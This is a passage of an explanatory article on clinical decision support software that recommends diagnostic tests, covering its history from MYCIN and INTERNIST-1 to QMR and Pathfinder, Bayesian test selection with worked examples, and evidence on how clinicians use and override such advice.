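# Clinical decision support that recommends diagnostic tests

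## What is a system that recommends diagnostic tests?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that matches a patient's data to medical knowledge and gives the clinician advice. Much of it concerns drugs, but a smaller group of systems advises on diagnostic tests, such as whether to measure the potassium in a patient's blood, scan an aching back, or look for a particular bacterium in a stool sample. The clinician decides whether to order the test. An order is a formal instruction to carry out a test or treatment, and clinicians now usually place it in the electronic health record (EHR), the computer system in which they also read and write the patient's notes.

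Such software dates from the 1970s. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes the early programs as time-consuming, poorly connected to other systems and often of academic interest only. Doctors and lawyers were already asking who would be at fault if a physician followed a bad recommendation from a program whose reasoning nobody could fully explain.

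A system that recommends diagnostic tests advises ordering or not ordering a test, or offers a choice of tests. Roshanov, You and colleagues (2011) used this workable definition in *Can computerized clinical decision support systems improve practitioners' diagnostic test ordering behavior?* They excluded programs that only interpret results, only suggest a diagnosis, or only display facts such as a test's price. They defined "test" broadly, to include a blood pressure reading or a foot examination in a diabetic patient. Of the 35 randomised trials they found, 17 dealt with monitoring a known disease, eight with monitoring a treatment (for instance, checking liver enzymes when a patient starts a statin), and only six with finding out what was wrong with a patient. Most of this trial evidence is therefore about routine checks, and it may not apply to the harder task of diagnosing a patient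 with a puzzling illness.

The history of these systems has some use outside medicine, because arguments about whether AI should only advise or should also act tend to be short of measurements. In medicine, software has for about fifty years advised on what to find out while a person decides whether to find it out, and researchers have tested this arrangement in randomised trials. US law relies on the same division of labour. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that some advisory software falls outside that regulation. One of the four conditions is that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation themselves, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The parallel with current AI is loose, since much of this software applies simple rules written by hand, but the clinician's side has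 changed much less, and a busy professional still sees suggestions on a screen that may or may not be worth reading.

### From the patient's data to the result

Diuretics are drugs that make the kidneys pass more water and salt. Some also lower the potassium in the blood, occasionally far enough to disturb the heartbeat, so patients taking them need a blood test from time to time. McDonald (1976), in *Protocol-based computer reminders, the quality of care and the non-perfectability of man*, used this case in an early study of computer prompts, with a rule that reminds the physician to check the potassium if the patient takes a diuretic.

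In clinics today, these systems base their recommendations on the patient's record, so they can use only what somebody has entered in the place where the rule looks for it. Sutton and colleagues describe a system meant to prompt vaccination in patients without a spleen. It was triggered by the problem list, which names a patient's conditions, but 71% of the patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy" did not have the operation on that list. Drug lists have a similar weakness. Some show what a pharmacy dispensed and others what a doctor ordered, but neither proves that the patient takes the drugs.

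Next, the software applies its knowledge. Sutton and colleagues divide a system into three parts: a base of rules or a trained model together with the data, an inference engine that applies them to the patient, and a means of communication, usually a screen. For the diuretic, one IF-THEN rule is enough. If the patient takes the drug and the record shows no recent potassium result, the system recommends the test. Other ways of choosing a test use probabilities and costs, which the next section explains.

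The advice then has to reach somebody who can act on it. In *Approaches to developing and implementing a molecular diagnostics stewardship program*, a subcommittee of the American Society for Microbiology warned that an alert seen only by a nurse entering orders for a doctor is unlikely to change the doctor's decision. Clinicians who do receive an alert may also dismiss it without taking it in. In *A mixed-methods study assessing the performance of a clinical decision support tool*, Peaper, Rathod and colleagues (2025) telephoned clinicians at Yale New Haven Hospital who had just dismissed an alert about a patient's laxatives, and some of them first learned about the laxatives from the call.

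If the clinician orders the potassium test, the laboratory's part begins. In 1981 George Lundberg named the process the "brain-to-brain loop". *Challenges with communication of critical laboratory results in a resource-limited setting* lists nine steps: ordering, collection, identification, transport, separation, analysis, reporting, interpretation and action. Lundberg later added a tenth, the outcome for the patient. According to *Errors within the total laboratory testing process*, 62 to 68% of laboratory errors arise before the analysis, for example when someone draws blood from the wrong patient, and only 13 to 15% during it. An order can also fail because a hospital lacks supplies. Sutton and colleagues cite experts who had seen hospitals run out of kits for detecting hidden blood in stool while the software, which had no data on stocks, kept encouraging clinicians to order the test.

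Finally, the potassium result returns to the record, and someone has to read it and decide whether to prescribe a supplement, change the drug, or leave things alone. The patient gains nothing from the recommendation until then. The rule also uses the new result, and makes no further recommendation until the next check is due.

Trials measure results at different points along this route. In Roshanov and colleagues' collection, Lo (2009) counted whether doctors ordered the right baseline tests when they prescribed a new drug, while Feldstein (2006) counted whether patients had completed their tests by day 25. A system could do well on the first measure and poorly on the second.

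### The forms the advice takes

The oldest form is a program that the clinician chooses to consult. The clinician types in the patient's findings and receives a list of possible diagnoses, and some programs also suggest a test that would help tell them apart. The program gives no advice unless the clinician thinks to consult it, and typing in the findings takes time.

A reminder is advice, on paper or on screen, that a test or other action is due. It arrives without a request, as McDonald's potassium prompts did, but if the clinician does not act on it, no test is done. Reminders can also go to staff other than doctors. Sutton and colleagues mention an intensive care system that prompted nurses to measure blood glucose at intervals set by a local protocol.

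An interruptive alert stops the clinician's work on screen until the clinician answers it. Hospitals often build such alerts as best practice advisories (BPAs), which are rule-triggered messages in the EHR that recommend or discourage an action. A soft stop lets the clinician dismiss the message and proceed, while a hard stop blocks the action until the clinician meets some condition. What counts as an answer depends partly on the alert's design, since one of the buttons may be preselected.

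Other advice responds to an order that the clinician has already started or placed. This is common in imaging. *Beyond Imaging Overuse* describes how software can respond to a request for a scan by suggesting a better-suited examination or by giving information about radiation and cost. At Virginia Mason Medical Center, an American hospital, clinicians had to answer a series of questions before they could order certain scans, and the system proposed an alternative when it turned a request down. Laboratories can comment even later. Roshanov and colleagues include a trial by Thomas (2006) in which the laboratory's computer added messages discouraging inappropriate future use of nine tests.

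A default order is preselected and goes ahead unless the clinician removes it. If the clinician does nothing, the test is ordered, whereas with a reminder it is not. *Clinical decision support improves the appropriateness of laboratory test ordering* reports the ELMO trial, which used a system close to this. General practitioners picked a complaint or chronic condition in the order form, received a list of tests based on Flemish guidelines, and could add, change or delete tests before confirming. A later section covers software that goes further and places the order itself.

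### Adding a test and dropping one

McDonald's prompts were meant to add a test that the doctor might forget, while the Yale alert was meant to remove one. *Clostridioides difficile* is a gut bacterium that can cause dangerous diarrhoea, but some people carry it harmlessly. The usual tests detect the organism and its capacity to make toxins, not the illness itself, so a carrier whose diarrhoea is caused by a laxative can test positive and be treated for an infection they do not have. When a clinician ordered the test for someone who had received a laxative in the previous 24 hours, a BPA therefore appeared with "Remove" preselected and "Keep" as the other choice.

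Most research has looked at systems that recommend adding tests. Only four of the systems that Roshanov and colleagues reviewed were explicitly intended to reduce testing. A prompt to add a test reminds the clinician of something overlooked, whereas a prompt to drop one challenges a decision that the clinician or a superior has just made. Wrong advice to add a test costs money and may produce a false alarm, but wrong advice to drop one can leave a disease undetected. A completed test counts as a success when the advice was to add it, and usually as a failure when the advice was to drop it. Some advice both adds and drops a test, by proposing a different one in place of the test the clinician is ordering.

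### Uptake, acceptance and override

Uptake is the share of eligible occasions on which clinicians use a decision support system. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, pooled 55 studies of CDS of every kind, not only for tests, and found an average uptake of 34.2%. Uptake averaged 26.1% where researchers counted events, such as single alerts, 32.9% where they counted patients or visits, and 65.6% where they counted clinicians. The last figure is higher because a clinician who tried the system once in the whole study counts as a user. Uptake varied so much between trials that the pooled average is a poor guide to any one system. Only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies reported uptake, and Kouri and colleagues suspect that the true average is lower, since researchers with good uptake have more reason to publish it.

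Acceptance is the share of recommendations that clinicians follow. It differs from uptake, and Kouri and colleagues argue that the decision to use a system and the decision to follow its advice have different causes. The Yale study shows how much the acceptance rate can depend on how alerts are counted. The alert fired 3,376 times, and clinicians accepted it 42.3% of the time. But many of them removed the order, immediately entered it again, and chose "Keep" when the alert came back. Peaper and colleagues therefore grouped all alerts to one clinician about one patient within five minutes into a single interaction and recorded how it ended. This gave 2,567 interactions and an acceptance rate of 25.4%. The second figure is better for most purposes because it reflects the clinician's final decision.

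An override is a clinician's decision to go against a recommendation shown to them. In the Yale study, it meant that the clinician's final choice was "Keep", which happened in 1,913 interactions. Only 1,165 of those (60.9%) led to a completed test, perhaps partly because the laboratory rejected formed stools. An override rate is therefore not a testing rate. Override and acceptance rates add up to 100% only where the software forces an answer, because a clinician who never looks at a paper reminder has neither followed the advice nor decided against it.

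### How the losses multiply

An invented example shows what these rates do in combination. Suppose that 100 patients need a certain test.

| Step (invented figures) | Patients remaining | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Patient needs the test | 100 | – |
| Software recognises the need | 80 | 80% |
| Clinician reads the advice | 60 | 75% |
| Clinician orders the test | 30 | 50% |
| Patient has the test | 27 | 90% |

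No single step looks alarming, but 73 patients still go without the test. The overall yield is the product of the shares at each step: 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.27. An evaluator could truthfully report acceptance as 50% (of advice read) or 37.5% (of advice issued), but the figure that matters to the patients is the 27% yield.

Fixing only one step would also have a limited effect. If the software recognised every patient who needed the test and the other shares stayed the same, about 34 patients would get it. If instead every clinician who read the advice followed it, 54 would. Both estimates are probably too high because the other shares may change. Clinicians who skip the advice now could well be the ones who would decline it if they read it.

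Some of the 27 tests would have been done without the software. If 15 of these patients would have had the test anyway, the advice added 12 tests, and measuring that requires a comparison group. The table also omits patients whom the software flags but who do not need the test. If there are 40 of them, clinicians receive 120 prompts, a third of them wrong, which gives them a fair reason to read later prompts less carefully.

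## How does a system decide which test to recommend?

The potassium rule recommends a test whenever two facts hold, because the doctor who wrote it decided in advance that such patients need one. Other systems choose a test for each patient by estimating which diseases the patient may have and how much each possible result would change that estimate. The calculation for a single test is short, and it explains much of what the larger programs did well and badly.

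### From a test result to a probability

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. The chance that a patient with a positive result has the disease also depends on the pre-test probability, which is the chance that the patient has the disease before the test result is known. Bayes' rule uses these three numbers to calculate the chance of disease after a positive result.

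Among 100 patients with a 20% pre-test probability of disease, 20 are expected to be ill. With a test that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 18 of those 20 test positive, as do eight of the 80 healthy patients. A positive result therefore means a 69% chance of disease (18 out of 26). Of the 74 patients who test negative, two are ill, so the chance of disease after a negative result is about 3%.

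A positive result on the same test is much less conclusive when the disease is rare. Among 1,000 patients with a pre-test probability of 2%, 20 are ill and 18 of them test positive, while 980 are healthy and 98 of them test positive. A positive result therefore raises the chance of disease to only 15.5%.

Programs usually do this calculation with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. Each result has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common that result is among the ill as among the healthy. For a positive result here it is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and for a negative result it is 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth.

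Odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 9 gives odds of 2.25, which is 69% again. If a second test's errors are unrelated to those of the first, the program multiplies by the second test's likelihood ratio too. This condition is important, and many programs multiplied the ratios even when it didn't hold.

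### When a result would change the decision

To decide whether to test, a system needs both the patient's probability of disease and the threshold probability above which treatment does more good than harm. Suppose treating a sick patient gains 10 units of health and treating a healthy one loses 4, for example through side effects. Treatment breaks even at the probability p where 10p = 4(1 − p), so p = 4/14, or about 29%. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, give the general formula, which is the harm of treating a healthy patient divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating a sick one. The threshold varies greatly between diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which clinicians may treat even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious lung lesion,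 where they want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before starting chemotherapy.

A test helps only if some result would move the patient's probability of disease across the treatment threshold. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding with the test result rather than without it. If the probability is 20%, the doctor would not treat without a test, which scores zero. With the test, the doctor treats the 26 patients out of 100 who test positive, gaining 18 × 10 = 180 from those who have the disease and losing 8 × 4 = 32 from those who don't. The net gain is 148, or 1.48 per patient, before subtracting the cost of the test. If the probability is 2%, a positive result raises it only to 15.5%, well below the 29% threshold, so the doctor would treat nobody and the test is worth nothing.

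| Pre-test probability | After a positive result | After a negative result | Best choice without the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15.5% | 0.2% | Do not treat | 0 |
| 20% | 69% | 3% | Do not treat | 1.48 |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | Treat | 1.30 |
| 90% | 99% | 50% | Treat | 0 |

The last row is less intuitive. A negative result cuts the probability from 90% to 50%, but the doctor should still treat at 50%, so the result doesn't change the decision.

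Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, turned this reasoning into a rule for physicians. If the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, the physician should neither test nor treat. If it is above a "test-treatment" threshold, the physician should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile only between the two. In the example, the lower threshold is about 4%, where a positive result would raise the probability to 29%, and the upper is about 78%, where a negative result would lower it to 29%.

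Those limits ignore the price, discomfort and risk of the test. If these add up to 1 unit, the range shrinks to between 15% and 57%. If they exceed about 2.3 units, nobody should have the test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* applies the two thresholds to tuberculosis, where doctors often have to rely on an imperfect final test.

The method needs a pre-test probability, the accuracy of the test, and benefit and harm measured on the same scale. Clinicians rarely have all of these written down. The simple formula also assumes that the probability of disease and the benefit of treatment are unrelated, an assumption that *The threshold model revisited* relaxes. A patient with many typical findings may be both more likely to have the disease and more seriously affected by it, and so benefit more than average from treatment.

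### Choosing one test after another

A doctor seeing a patient with a persistent cough may have dozens of possible diseases to consider and dozens of tests to choose from. Gorry and Barnett (1968), in *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*, described a program for sequential diagnosis, which means choosing tests one at a time based on earlier results. The program had a store of medical knowledge, a part that applied Bayes' rule to the findings, and a part that picked the next test.

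Gorry (1967), in *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, sets out what a user had to supply:

- every possible disease and its starting probability
- the probability of each finding in each disease
- the cost of each test
- the cost of every possible mistake, meaning each pairing of a true disease with a wrong diagnosis

For the patient with a cough, the program worked out a probability for each disease. For each available test, it then added the cost of the test to the expected cost of misdiagnosis once the result was known. It compared these totals with the expected cost of naming a diagnosis straight away and chose the option with the lowest. If that was a chest X-ray, the doctor ordered it and typed in the findings, and the program ran the calculation again. It stopped when no test was worth its cost. If the doctor rejected a suggested test, the program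 offered the next best.

Warner, Rutherford and Houtchens (1972) pointed out in *A Sequential Bayesean Approach to History Taking and Diagnosis* that in a branching set of yes-or-no questions, one untypical answer can send the patient down a branch where the vital questions are never asked. A sequential program that recalculates every probability after each answer can recover from an untypical answer.

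Gorry tried the program on a very small sample, 12 real cases of bone tumour, starting with about nine easily observed findings for each. The program used about 17 findings per case, compared with about 30 when it received everything available. It reached the same diagnosis either way, and agreed with the pathologist in ten of the 12 cases. The saving was less useful than it sounds, because most of these "tests" were features that a doctor reads off a single X-ray, and once the X-ray exists the extra readings cost almost nothing.

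The costs were also invented. Gorry set every test at 1 and every misdiagnosis at 100,000, and called the numbers "quite arbitrary". Borst (1999), in a commentary also titled *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*, quotes figures of 1,000,000 for calling a malignant tumour benign and 100,000 for the reverse. It is hard to say where such numbers should come from or whose they should be, since a patient, a hospital and a taxpayer could reasonably give different ones. The choice of numbers affects the advice. In one simulated case, Gorry's program chose a tumour to which it gave a probability of 24% over another at 76%, because he had set a much higher cost for missing the first.

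The probabilities are also hard to obtain, especially for rare diseases. Borst re-examined Gorry and Barnett's published results on congenital heart disease and found that the program gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.69 for diseases with more than ten cases and 0.26 for diseases with fewer. Borst acknowledged that this difference could be due to chance, but a program would be expected to do worse on diseases it had learned from only a few patients.

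A patient may also have two illnesses at once, but the simple form of Bayes' rule assumes that one disease explains all the findings. Gorry's example was a patient with a severe cough and a sore ankle. His program grouped findings that a single disease could explain and worked first on the group with the most serious likely causes, so it investigated symptoms of a possible cancer before those of a cold.

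### Looking only one test ahead

Ideally the program would compare whole sequences of tests, but there are too many for this to be practical. In Gorry's example, 20 tests can be arranged in 1,860,480 different sequences of five, even before counting the two possible results of each test. He therefore let the user limit how many steps ahead the program searched, and he set the limit at one in his bone tumour experiments.

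This shortcut can give wrong advice, as the worked example shows. At a pre-test probability of 2%, the test was worth nothing, because a positive result raised the probability to only 15.5%, below the 29% threshold. But if the doctor orders a second test, equally accurate and with unrelated errors, only for patients who are positive on the first, two positive results raise the probability to 62%. The pair of tests is worth about 0.12 units per patient, so it is worth doing if each test costs less than about 0.11. A program that looks only one test ahead would recommend neither. Screening programmes depend on planning for the second test, since doctors rarely treat on the screening result alone.

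Gorry ran into a version of this problem when, in a set of simulated cases, he assigned a very high loss to missing one tumour that was hard to rule out. The program then diagnosed that tumour every time, after few tests, because no single test would lower the expected loss enough to justify its cost.

Heckerman and colleagues proposed a partial remedy that first ranks the tests by their individual value. If no single test is worth its cost, the method evaluates the top two together, then the top three, and so on. If it finds a worthwhile group, it recommends the first test in that group. Evaluating a large group exactly would mean considering every combination of results, and the number of combinations doubles with each added test. To avoid this, the method adds the logarithms of the likelihood ratios instead of multiplying the ratios, and approximates the sum with a bell curve, which a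 sum of many independent quantities roughly follows.

The cited evidence does not settle how much worse recommendations become in practice when a system looks only one test ahead. In Gorry's work on congenital heart disease, this shortcut did not noticeably reduce diagnostic accuracy. A cited proof also shows that it is optimal under narrow conditions, including that each disease determines its findings with certainty. Looking one test ahead is probably adequate where several tests are useful on their own, and poor where an inexpensive first test matters only because of the test that follows it.

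### MYCIN and INTERNIST-1: asking without probabilities

Many builders of medical programs in the 1970s gave up on probability. Edward Shortliffe, who wrote the best known of these programs, listed the reasons in his foreword to Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991). Builders thought that using probability would require them to make the false assumption that findings were unrelated, collect huge numbers of probabilities, keep the tables up to date, and find enough computing power.

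Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford wrote MYCIN, a program to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics. It held several hundred IF-THEN rules. One rule was roughly that if the patient has bacteria in the blood with no other known source, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (strength 0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

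MYCIN chose its questions by backward chaining, which means working back from a conclusion to the facts that would support it. To identify an organism, the program checked the conditions of every rule that could name one. If a condition depended on where the bacteria had entered the body and that fact was missing, the program looked for rules that could supply it, and asked the doctor if none could. If an early condition in a rule failed, the program dropped the rule without asking about the remaining conditions.

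The method needs only rules, which experts find easier to state than probabilities. It also makes each question easy to justify, since MYCIN could display the rule it was trying to apply. However, MYCIN asked for a fact because some rule mentioned it, regardless of cost or how much the answer was likely to matter. This did little harm when the answer was already in the chart, but it would be a poor basis for sending a patient for a biopsy.

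The strengths, called certainty factors, were another weak point. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths of 0.4 and 0.6, MYCIN combined them as 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.76. This is reasonable if the rules rest on separate evidence, but the result is too high if they rest on much the same evidence.

INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, covered most of internal medicine, with profiles of about 500 diseases. Its builders, who included the physician Jack Myers, gave each finding in a profile two scores: evoking strength, which measured how strongly the finding suggested the disease, and frequency, which measured how often patients with the disease had the finding. Each finding also had a score for how important it was to explain. The program ranked diseases by adding points for findings that fitted the disease and subtracting points for expected findings that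 were absent and important findings left unexplained.

INTERNIST-1 chose its next question based on the differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the patient's findings. When many diseases were close competitors, it tried to rule some out by asking about findings that nearly every patient with the disease has. The absence of such a finding is strong evidence against the disease. When only a few were competing, it asked about findings common in one and rare in the others. When one disease was well ahead, it asked about findings that strongly suggest that disease. It generally asked for history and examination before laboratory tests, and for cheap tests before invasive ones. Borst notes that its successor, QMR, still labelled each proposed test with a rough grade of cost.

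These strategies resemble what doctors say they do, and no single number had to be exact. However, the scores took a lot of work to produce. Borst estimates that building and maintaining QMR's knowledge took more than 35 person-years. The program also did not compare a test's worth with its cost, so it could not use that comparison to decide when to stop testing. INTERNIST-1 also handled time and anatomy poorly, although doctors choose many tests based on the order in which symptoms appeared or the organ where they seem to start.

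### Pathfinder's return to probability

By the mid-1980s David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani were building Pathfinder, a program that used probability and value of information throughout. It helped pathologists identify diseases from slices of lymph node under the microscope. This was a good task to choose because more than 60 diseases can affect a lymph node, and Heckerman cites studies in which non-specialists' diagnoses differed from experts' as much as half the time. The single-disease assumption also suits pathology better than most of medicine, as Heckerman points out in his memoir *Heckerthoughts* (2023).

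In a session described in the book, the pathologist reports that follicles, which are round clusters of cells, fill more than 90% of the area, lie back to back and show a marked polarity. The pathologist then asks what to look at next. For every feature not yet reported, the program calculates the value of knowing it and subtracts the cost of looking, which includes money, delay and the tedium of the search. It lists the four best features, with monocytoid cells first. When the pathologist reports that these cells are prominent, only one possible disease remains, the early phase of AIDS.

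The user could follow the list or enter any other feature. Pathfinder gave advice only on request, and its advice covered both expensive laboratory tests and features on a slide the pathologist already had.

The first version treated all findings as unrelated once the disease was known. Its builders knew this was false, and it could cause large errors. In the worked example, a single positive result moved the odds from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of 69%. If a program has two names for the same finding and counts it twice, the odds become 20.25 and the probability 95%, without any new information. The program then overstates the probability and stops testing too soon. Medical findings seldom overlap completely, but they often overlap in part. Gorry had let users declare that two findings were related, for instance that they could not occur together, but somebody had to know of each relation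 and enter it.

The error did less damage than critics had feared. *Heckerthoughts* reports that the first version worked well enough for its builders to start a company based on it. Heckerman later built a version that represented the relations among findings. A full description needed 75,000 probabilities, and shortcuts he invented still left 14,000 for the expert to supply. Drawing the structure alone took about 40 hours. In a formal comparison, he judged the gain in diagnostic accuracy well worth the extra work.

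That comparison measured diagnoses, and a good diagnosis does not prove that the program chose its questions well. Heckerman's *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, an earlier study on lymph-node cases, proposed as future work applying the same measures to the program's advice about what to look at next. Value-of-information calculations are sound if their inputs are right, but there is much less evidence that the resulting recommendations are better than an experienced pathologist's own choices.

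### Rules and scores that do the sums in advance

Few doctors used these consultation programs in ordinary practice, as the next section explains. The advice that reached clinics came mostly from simple rules such as McDonald's potassium reminder, which calculates no probability. Its author had judged that, for patients taking diuretics in general, the risk was high enough and the test cheap enough to justify periodic checks. In effect, this judgment placed the whole group above the testing threshold, and the computer only had to keep track of dates.

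The Arden syntax, a standard that first appeared in 1992, gave such rules a common written form so that hospitals could share them. Each rule is a separate module with an "evoke" part that specifies the event that triggers it, such as a new prescription for a diuretic. The "data" part lists the facts to fetch, such as the date of the last potassium result. The "logic" part contains the condition to check, such as whether that result is too old, and the "action" part contains the message to send.

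Modules proved harder to share than the standard suggests, because hospitals store potassium results under different names and in different places. The standard leaves those details in curly brackets for each hospital to fill in, so a module written in one hospital does not run in another until somebody rewrites the part in brackets.

Rules need only coded facts and a sensible interval between tests, less than the other methods require. But they handle differences between patients poorly. A patient with failing kidneys gets the same reminder as one with healthy kidneys unless the author wrote a separate rule for each. Each module also runs on its own, so a patient with several conditions may set off many reminders at once, with no indication of which matters most.

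A prediction rule falls between the two approaches. The Wells score for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, adds points for seven items, such as 1.5 for a heart rate above 100 and 1 for coughing blood. In the common two-level version, a patient with 4 points or fewer gets a blood test called D-dimer, and a patient with more than 4 goes straight to a CT scan. This applies the threshold approach with the calculations done in advance. D-dimer is positive in many people without a clot, but it misses few clots, so a negative result can rule one out when the pre-test probability is low. When the probability is high, too much risk remains after a negative result, so the blood test would only delay the scan.

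A doctor can work out the Wells score for a clot in the lungs from a few facts without a computer, though software can add up the points and suggest the test. Its largest weakness as an automatic rule is that one item depends on the doctor's judgement. The doctor gives 3 points if a clot seems at least as likely as any other explanation. Software can fetch the patient's pulse from the record, but it has to ask the doctor for this judgement, which can change the recommended test. A patient with a fast pulse who is coughing blood has 2.5 points and would get a blood test, but the extra 3 points raise the total to 5.5 and change the recommendation to a scan.

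## How much were the early diagnostic expert systems used, and why?

Doctors made little use of most of the consultation programs of the 1970s and 1980s, although several performed well in tests. By the end of 1978, Rogers, Ryack and Moeller, at a US Navy medical laboratory, could list 58 computer aids to diagnosis that had been tried on cases. Their review dealt with what made such programs accurate. In *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) found that most studies still measured only the computer's accuracy and did not have clinicians use the program. Evaluators paid even less attention to whether the tests a program suggested were worth doing.

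### MYCIN and ONCOCIN at Stanford

MYCIN, the Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, had one of the most careful early tests. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a physician who did not know the program's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. MYCIN, five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from written summaries of the cases. Eight outside experts then graded these prescriptions and the treatment each patient had actually received, 100 in all, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

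The experts rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, against an average of 55.5% for the five specialists and 30% for the student. The best specialist scored 62.5%, only two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN, so it is safer to say MYCIN matched the specialists than that it beat them. The experts also disagreed with each other. In one case, four chose penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

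MYCIN could also recommend further tests, but the experts did not grade that advice. Yu and colleagues report, without giving figures, that trials on several hundred other cases had confirmed the program's competence at recommending tests.

No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, its builders explain that they could have tried it with patients at little extra cost, but expected doctors to reject it. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the shared machine was busy, a consultation could take half an hour or an hour. MYCIN also set the order of the questions, because it worked backward from possible conclusions, so a doctor who knew the crucial fact could not enter it until the relevant question came up.

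MYCIN's builders also doubted that doctors wanted its help, since most seemed satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics. Other reasons had little to do with doctors. Two of the project's infection experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the knowledge base was hard to find, and the builders wanted to start on a better design. MYCIN's lack of use therefore reflects its builders' prediction of what doctors would do, and nobody measured whether doctors would refuse to use it.

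Their next program, ONCOCIN, gives some support to the forecast. It advised Stanford's cancer doctors on chemotherapy under experimental protocols, which are detailed written treatment plans, and the clinic began using it in May 1981. It replaced a paper form that the doctors already had to fill in. They entered the patient's data in any order on a screen that looked like the form. This took five to seven minutes. ONCOCIN then proposed a treatment, laboratory tests and X-rays, and the doctor could change any of them. A printer at the front desk printed a list of the tests to order and their dates.

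ONCOCIN was much quicker than MYCIN and saved the doctors a chore, but the two programs differed in other ways too. Oncologists had helped design ONCOCIN, and its advice came mostly from protocols they had already agreed to follow, so it challenged their judgement less than MYCIN would have. Its builders also described its use as limited, and it covered one clinic.

### INTERNIST-1 and the "Greek oracle"

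INTERNIST-1, the Pittsburgh program for all of internal medicine, did less well against experts. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, ran it on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published for teaching. Of the patients' 43 confirmed diagnoses, the program found 25, the hospital's clinicians had found 28, and the experts whom the journal invited to discuss the cases found 35. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

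One INTERNIST-1 consultation, published in full, was about a woman with liver disease. The user typed in 65 findings, in the program's vocabulary, before it asked anything. It then asked about her blood cholesterol, which would have helped separate two liver diseases, but the published case did not give the value. Later it asked about spinal fluid, but nobody had taken a sample. With no useful questions left, the program relaxed its criteria for a conclusion and made a diagnosis. A published case cannot supply new test results, so this kind of evaluation cannot show whether the tests the program requested would have been worth doing.

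An INTERNIST-1 consultation usually took 60 to 90 minutes, according to *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010). The user also needed a research account on a computer at Stanford.

Two members of the project, Miller and Masarie, later argued in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990) that the early developers had chosen an over-ambitious model, and that this helped to explain why so few doctors had accepted their programs. In the "Greek oracle" model, the doctor supplies all the data, waits, and receives a verdict. The main objection, given in Miller's history, is that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case. A doctor may be stuck on one point and have no use for a program that spends an hour working through the rest. Miller also thought that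 a program could only assist with diagnosis, because the evidence includes the patient's own story and often emerges over a long time.

Quick Medical Reference (QMR) was a set of tools meant to leave the doctor in charge. It kept INTERNIST-1's knowledge base but ran on a personal computer and answered narrower questions, often within seconds. A doctor could enter fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and mild anaemia, and get a ranked list of 135 possible diagnoses, with infection of the heart valves first. If the doctor already suspected a disease, QMR could suggest which unchecked findings to look for next to help confirm it. For a patient with diabetes, it could list signs of complications to screen for, such as protein in the urine.

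INTERNIST-1 chose its questions from its own ranking of the possible diseases, while this QMR function started from the doctor's suspicion. Starting from the suspicion was quicker, but if it was wrong, the doctor got a list of tests for the wrong disease unless they thought to use one of the other tools.

QMR came closest to testing Miller and Masarie's argument, with mixed results. One of the team left the university in 1990 to sell it, and a drug-database company, First Databank, soon bought the business. Alper, an internist who worked on QMR at First Databank, reports in *Are Medical Decision Support Systems Helpful?* (2006) that it peaked at several hundred subscribing physicians and was last updated in 2001. That was far more doctors than could ever run INTERNIST-1, but still a tiny share of the profession.

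Miller suspects that customers left because of poor training. When his team taught QMR at meetings of the American College of Physicians, a one-hour lecture was not enough even for very capable doctors, so the team gave them three half-days of practice. Alper is more critical of the product. He says that entering a case was slow, the advanced functions took up to six months to master, and the company would not pay to keep the program up to date. Both men were insiders giving their impressions, and neither measured why customers left.

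### QMR, Iliad and DXplain put to the test

By the 1990s QMR had rivals, including Iliad and DXplain. A group around Homer Warner, an early researcher on sequential questioning, developed Iliad, which estimated a probability for each disease. In *The Iliad Program*, Warner presented it as a personal consultant for family doctors that could also advise on a cost-effective choice of tests. DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital first released in 1986, turned a list of findings into a ranked list of diseases and suggested how to follow them up.

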